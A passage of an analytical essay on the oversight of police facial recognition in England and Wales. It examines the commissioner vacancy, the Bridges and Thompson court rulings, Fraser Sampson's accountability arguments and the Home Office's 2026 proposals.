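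The bill failed when the 2024 general election cut short the parliamentary session, but the office had already begun to wind down. Tony Eastaugh, whom ministers appointed in December 2023 to oversee its closure, left in August 2024. Nobody replaced him for almost eleven months. Francesca Whitelaw, a barrister, then served only as interim Biometrics Commissioner, from July to October 2025, and Webster took over both roles on 1 November. England and Wales therefore had no Surveillance Camera Commissioner for more than a year, while the government was paying for new facial recognition vans and the Met was starting its Croydon pilot. In *Commissioner welcomes Annual Report for England and Wales*, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner called for an end to the UK government's indecision.

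Whitelaw (2026), in *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report*, says about 550 national security determinations were awaiting review when she took office. She reviewed 136, but new ones came in faster, and 677 were waiting when she left. The police could lawfully keep the DNA and fingerprints while cases awaited review. She ordered deletion in four of the 136 cases. At that rate, the backlog would include about 20 people whose biometrics the police were keeping without good enough reason.

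The vacancy also meant that the police risked losing biometrics. Their computer system destroys biometrics when a determination expires, and some determinations were due to expire before a Commissioner could look at them. Officials had to devise a way to return those cases to chief officers in time for them to consider renewal.

### The case that existing law is enough

For years the Home Office and the police maintained that Britain already had a "comprehensive legal framework" for facial recognition. They relied on the common law power to prevent and detect crime, together with statutes on police evidence, data protection, equality and human rights. This position is reasonable because general laws apply to a new technology from the first day, while a special statute may be out of date by the time Parliament passes it. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, has urged ministers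 to enable such tools rather than over-regulate them.

The first major test was *Bridges*, Ed Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that use unlawful in two respects, as *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, explains. The public sector equality duty required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it had not done so. Its policy also left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". To meet that standard, published rules must let people tell roughly when the police may use a power against them.

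*Bridges* supports both sides of the argument. The Home Office's position is helped by the fact that the court did not forbid facial recognition and found the force's failings by applying ordinary human rights and equality law. Critics can reply that the court also took into account the Surveillance Camera Code, which the government later tried to abolish, and that the failings led to a ruling only because a member of the public went to court.

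### The 2026 judgment

The second test came in May 2024, when Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's cameras had mistaken for his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Met. The force then reviewed its policy and issued a new version that September. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, the new policy removed broad categories that had allowed officers to put victims, people at risk of harm and associates of wanted people on watchlists. In 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, said the Met's policy was incompatible with human rights law and intervened in the case.

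The High Court found for the Met on 21 April 2026. According to the official summary, the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the Met's policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also limits who may go on a watchlist and requires officers to assess whether each deployment is proportionate.

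The argument was mostly about crime hotspots. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) explains that the Met divides London into hexagons, scores each on three years of crime data, and designates those in the top quarter of each local command area as hotspots. Officers may also draw on "operational experience". The claimants said that the rules could justify cameras in more than half of London. The judges replied that a wide power is not necessarily arbitrary, and that "operational experience" meant the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

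This is a setback for Sampson's broader argument that the law has fallen behind the technology. The judges had seen no evidence that live facial recognition, or the way the police used it, had changed significantly since *Bridges*. They also found that a police force could satisfy human rights law with a careful policy of its own, without a new statute, so it is no longer accurate to say that the Met uses live facial recognition in a legal vacuum.

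The judgment covers much less than the Met's announcement suggests. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, so the court did not decide either point. It accepted that the Met might have used the same watchlist in two places, but treated this as a question about how officers applied the policy, which the case did not cover. It declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, calling the question speculation. It also did not deal with retrospective searches, custody photographs or footage from the public, where Sampson's criticism is strongest. Thompson said he would seek to appeal.

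A policy can also be lawful without adequate oversight. To find the policy lawful, the judges had to be satisfied that its rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Oversight means someone outside the police regularly checks whether officers follow those rules and can act if they don't. The judges praised the policy's chain of command, but the people in that chain work for the Met, which also wrote the policy and can rewrite it.

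The ICO does provide some outside oversight, but in 2023 Sampson told Parliament that he knew of no case in which a data regulator had intervened over police surveillance. He overlooked *Bridges*, in which the Information Commissioner had taken part, though by joining someone else's lawsuit rather than by using the regulator's own powers. In August 2026 the ICO was calling on forces to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026). The government long called the existing framework comprehensive, but it now plans a dedicated statute and a single oversight body (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026).

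Lawsuits are a poor substitute for regular inspection. Thompson waited more than two years for a ruling on a policy the Met wrote after stopping him. Even a clear win in court may change little if nobody enforces it, as has happened with custody photographs since 2012.

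## Matching accountability to what the technology can do

Sampson argues that the police should explain more, and answer for more, as their technology becomes more powerful. In *Accountability in action*, an article from his fourth month as Commissioner, Sampson (2021) wanted transparency, legitimacy and trust to grow along with police capabilities. He thought the public should know why a force was using a system, who had authorised it, and how that person had decided it was lawful and proportionate.

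By 2023 Sampson was telling Parliament that the more the police could do, the more they would need to tell people what they were not doing. In his 2024 column *AI is coming to policing*, he added the need for internal and external audits, independent verification and a way to intervene in time. He also wrote that a force using AI to issue uniforms needs to explain itself no more than a council would, but one using it to identify people at a distance must explain much more. He repeated the principle in his September 2026 column on police oversight boards.

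A police force can't show what it is not doing just by issuing a statement. If it says it searches a town's cameras only for missing people, someone outside the force needs to compare the case files with a complete log of who ran each search and why. Sampson doesn't go into this detail, but independent verification would require something like it.

### Three tests, applied to doorbell footage

Sampson asks three questions about any surveillance technology: what the police can do with it, what the law permits or requires, and what the public will support. *Remote biometric surveillance and policing* gives an example of police starting from the first question and neglecting the others. Some forces took algorithms designed to predict earthquake aftershocks and used them to predict street robbery, which damaged public trust.

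He doesn't work through a case himself, but the invented stabbing outside a railway station can serve as one.

The software can trace anyone in the footage the public sent in, not only the attacker, so the force needs to know what it could search for as well as what it intends to. It also needs to know how often the software picks the wrong person from dark doorbell video. Tests of the Met's live system don't measure that, because that system uses different software and different pictures.

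Data protection law probably allows the search for the attacker. It is much less clear whether officers could search the same footage a month later for a shoplifter. Liberty (2026), the civil liberties group whose lawyers acted for Ed Bridges, argued in its response to the government's consultation that images from doorbells and social media should need more justification than custody photographs.

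In *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*, Sampson reports a survey of 10,114 people by CENTRIC, his own research centre. It found that 61.3% supported police use of AI if it came with strong accountability and safeguards. Three quarters wanted mandatory accountability processes first, and fewer than a fifth thought there was enough accountability now, so the 61.3% figure doesn't show support for current practice. Support was highest for finding terrorists and people who sexually exploit children, so many people would probably accept the use of AI to search for a knifeman too. But a householder who sends the police a clip to help catch him has not agreed to let them build an archive of footage of the street.

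The tests therefore favour searching for the attacker, deleting the footage after the case and publishing an account of what officers did. They give a chief constable a useful list of things to consider, but are less useful when the answers conflict. If most people would welcome an unlawful search, the law has to prevail, yet Sampson writes of balancing all three. He calls the process "more gyroscope than see-saw", which gives officers little help in deciding what to do.

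### Judging a power by its potential reach

In his column on the survey, Sampson quotes Lord Kerr, a Supreme Court judge, who wrote that the legality of a power depends on "the potential reach of the power rather than its actual use". A law that gives the police too much power is still a problem if officers have so far used that power sparingly, because the next chief constable may not. On this view, a camera network that can find anyone in a town needs limits that match that ability, even if the police have only used it to look for lost children.

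Sampson doesn't mention that Kerr was dissenting in *Beghal v DPP* (2015), where the other judges upheld a power to stop and question travellers at ports and airports without suspicion. Kerr's view gained support in 2019, when the European Court of Human Rights found that the power, as it then stood, breached the right to private life.

The quotation supports Sampson's worry better than his remedy. Kerr argued that self-restraint is no substitute for legal limits, but a police force that shows what it is not doing proves only its self-restraint. That may reassure people, and it may expose a force that is lying, but it does not narrow the force's powers. Kerr's reasoning leads to statutory limits on what the police may do, which is closer to what Liberty wants.

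### Why Sampson opposes a ban

Sampson has opposed bans since he took office. He told the Financial Times in 2021 that he wanted a framework that let the police "reasonably use all means available" to do their duty, according to Biometric Update's summary of the interview, *UK Commissioner defends face biometrics use by police as practical necessity*.

Sampson's argument starts from human rights law, which obliges the state to protect people from death and inhuman treatment. The police must make reasonable use of the means they have, though they can't guarantee a result. As facial recognition becomes cheap and reliable, it becomes one of those means. In the 2021 article, he held that officers should be as accountable for not using an available tactic as for using it. He added that anyone who bans a tool takes responsibility for the ban being right in every future case.

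Sampson relies on *DSD* (2018) for the legal duty in his 2025 chapter. Two victims of the serial rapist John Worboys sued the Met, and the Supreme Court held that serious failures in an investigation can breach a victim's human rights. The case concerned failures in ordinary detective work, so it doesn't establish that a force must use facial recognition. The duty also covers only reasonable steps within the police's powers, so a chief constable would not be at fault for failing to use a power that Parliament had taken away.

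Parliament would then have to answer for the consequences, as Sampson says, but it already makes choices of this kind. It requires the police to destroy most unconvicted people's DNA profiles, even though some would probably help solve a later crime.

Sampson also compares facial recognition with the Taser, which he says British police adopted with far less resistance although it is an electric-shock weapon. The comparison leaves out the important difference that an officer uses a Taser on a particular person for a reason, whereas a live facial recognition camera scans everyone who passes.

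### Liberty and Big Brother Watch

Liberty wants the law to prohibit live facial recognition by default, with exceptions modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The police could use it to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder, rape and armed robbery. An independent authority would have to approve each use, though in an emergency the police could start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Liberty would not allow the police to use it at protests.

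These exceptions answer much of Sampson's objection, because the duty he relies on also concerns serious harm. The remaining disagreement is over routine deployments for a wide range of offences. Liberty accepts that independent approval of every retrospective search isn't feasible. It would instead limit those searches to offences serious enough for the police to keep a suspect's DNA under special rules, which would include the stabbing but not ordinary shoplifting.

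Big Brother Watch (2026) goes further and calls for an explicit ban on live facial recognition, with the EU rules as the minimum. It argues that people should not have to identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of something, and that live facial recognition checks everyone. Sampson's argument is strongest against this position, because a complete ban would stop officers from using cameras that might find an abducted child in a busy station. Big Brother Watch's best reply is that police trials tend to become permanent, so police who install a system to find an abducted child will soon use it to look for other people.

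Sampson's view of the EU law is unclear. In 2021 he criticised the draft because it might let some countries ban police facial recognition completely. In the 2025 chapter he cites the finished Act as an example of the principles-based, technology-neutral regulation he wants. But the Act specifically prohibits live facial recognition by the police, apart from listed exceptions.

### Where the principle runs out

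Under Sampson's principle, the police must account for more as their technology improves, but he doesn't specify how much accountability is enough or when they must not use the technology at all. Suppose a force wants to scan a high street for people who missed court hearings over shoplifting. It publishes its policy, logs every alert and invites an auditor. Liberty would still oppose the scan, because the offences are too minor and because, in its words, "necessity is not the same thing as utility". Sampson also says that a deployment must be necessary and proportionate, but he doesn't define those words closely enough to decide the case, and most of the dispute is about what they mean.

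In TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, suggests one limit, saying she would not expect the police to use the technology to find her over an unpaid parking fine. Few people would disagree, but it is harder to decide whether the police should use it for offences more serious than that and less serious than murder.

The principle is more useful for exposing practices that a force has not explained. According to Liberty, every Met deployment in 2025 used a watchlist of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation between places as far apart as Woolwich and Wembley. That suggests the force was not choosing names mainly because it expected those people to be nearby. The Met may have a good reason for this, but under Sampson's principle it should have to explain it.

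### Sampson's criticisms of the consultation

The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the department received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion.

Sampson responded to the consultation and then criticised it in his February 2026 column. He had called for a new framework in the 2025 chapter, but now wrote that it was "far from clear" one was needed. His most persuasive complaint was that the consultation, like the Surveillance Camera Code, left out images from the public. He also objected that it left shops' use of facial recognition unregulated.

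Sampson asked why facial recognition should have its own regulator when the government was already promising that mayors and councils would hold the police to account. But local politicians are unlikely to have the expertise to audit an algorithm, and dozens of local bodies may reach different conclusions about the same software. His own demand for independent verification is a good reason for a specialist regulator.

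He also asked why ministers had not used the existing Forensic Science Regulator, whose statutory code covers scientific methods for investigating crime. Using the regulator would make sense for testing accuracy, but it wouldn't settle whether the police should be scanning a particular high street at all, because that is not a scientific question.

Sampson's most contentious complaint was that what he called the "data rights" approach lets wanted people opt out of the technology used to find them. Under police guidance, signs should give people time to avoid the cameras. Liberty wants to strengthen this with 14 days' notice of most deployments and a route around the cameras. Sampson is right that it is odd to help a fugitive avoid detection, but the notice benefits everyone else too, and he has himself warned against covert use. The police could announce a deployment without offering a way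 around it, though he doesn't say whether he wants that.

The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) differed from Sampson in arguing that data protection law must remain central. The two positions are compatible if data protection law sets the minimum standard and a new statute adds rules specific to the police.

### How the November 2026 proposals compare

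On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced what it intends to do. The table compares its announcement with Sampson's main demands.

| What Sampson wants | What the Home Office proposes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Clear public rules on when and why the police may use the technology | A specific law requiring intelligence-led and proportionate use, plus a statutory police code | How the law will define necessity and proportionality |
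| Independent oversight with real consequences | A new body that can seek a court injunction in extreme cases | Its audit powers, expertise and budget |
| Proof that the technology works | Independent testing for bias by age, gender and race | Who sets the standards and approves each use |
| Evidence of what the police are not doing | No specific measure in the announcement | Whether forces must log searches for outside inspection |
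| Rules for footage from the public | No specific measure in the announcement | Whether the police code will cover it |
| Rules for shops and other private users | A separate statutory code for businesses | Who will enforce it |

The new body would be the biggest advance on the Commissioner's present powers over cameras. But it would have to persuade a court to stop a force, whereas the Commissioner can already order the destruction of some DNA profiles and fingerprints himself.

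The requirement for intelligence-led use may also restrict the police less than it seems. The Home Office says the police will use facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". With some 16,000 people on a watchlist, that would be true of almost any busy street in London. The rule will limit the police only if officers need a specific reason to expect particular people at a particular place.

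The government has partly addressed Sampson's complaint about scope. In its formal response, the Home Office says that the framework will cover other public bodies as well as law enforcement, and that the new body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers.

### Webster's questions and the Police Reform Bill

William Webster, the current Commissioner, welcomed the proposals on 17 November. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he listed seven matters that lacked detail. Several appear in the table, including the tests for necessity and proportionality, enforcement against businesses, and the new body's resources. He also asked who would judge whether each use of the technology was effective and acceptable, how national standards would emerge, and what meaningful oversight would look like in practice.

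His remaining question, which may matter most, was which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code of practice. Ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act, and the police need only "have regard to" the present Surveillance Camera Code. The Home Office says all forces will have to abide by the new code, which would be a real change if the bill makes it binding.

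The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, but it had not yet introduced the bill in Parliament when Webster made his statement. Until it does, nobody can check the promises against the bill's clauses.

The police are extending their use of the technology. On 20 November Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a newly announced Met trial in which 100 officers are using handheld facial recognition on London's streets. Sampson's principle implies that if officers can identify almost anyone they stop, the Met should be able to show how often they do it, on what grounds, and that they don't do it routinely.

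### Sampson's interest in Facewatch

Sampson discloses his directorship of Facewatch, though not always in much detail. The author's note under his Biometric Update columns lists him as a non-executive director at Facewatch without describing the company. A footnote in his 2025 chapter identifies it as a facial recognition company.

The omission matters most when he writes about shops, because a reader who doesn't know Facewatch would not realise that its customers are shops. In the February 2026 column, Sampson says retailers are discovering the "immediate, substantial and sustained preventative effect" of facial recognition on crime. He gives no figures, and the claim needs independent evidence before anyone relies on it.

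In the same column he warns that companies are selling "plug-and-play" facial recognition without any regulatory intervention, and asks whether the government should close the gap. New rules would bind Facewatch too, but they could also help an established supplier by making it harder for cheaper competitors to operate. The argument doesn't depend on Sampson's word, because Big Brother Watch, which is not trying to help Facewatch, also argues that the law should cover private bodies, particularly when they use live facial recognition, as does Page in *Two Cameras, Two Rules*.

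Sampson already opposed bans as Commissioner in 2021, so the directorship doesn't explain his view, but it does give him a financial reason not to change it. It also bears on his October 2026 column, *Do we trust supermarkets more than the police with our biometrics?*, because he helps to run a company on one side of that comparison.

The conflict became more direct in November 2026. According to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), Facewatch is introducing software called Facewatch Live that can send people's photos to the police without their knowledge. Big Brother Watch campaigns against Facewatch, and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, calls the business "a pre-crime mass surveillance system". But the feature the group describes links private cameras directly to the police, and Sampson has long said that rules for such links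 are missing. Liberty would apply the same rules to anything the police receive from a private system as to their own facial recognition. By Sampson's principle, Facewatch and the police should have to show which photos they share and what the police do and don't do with them.
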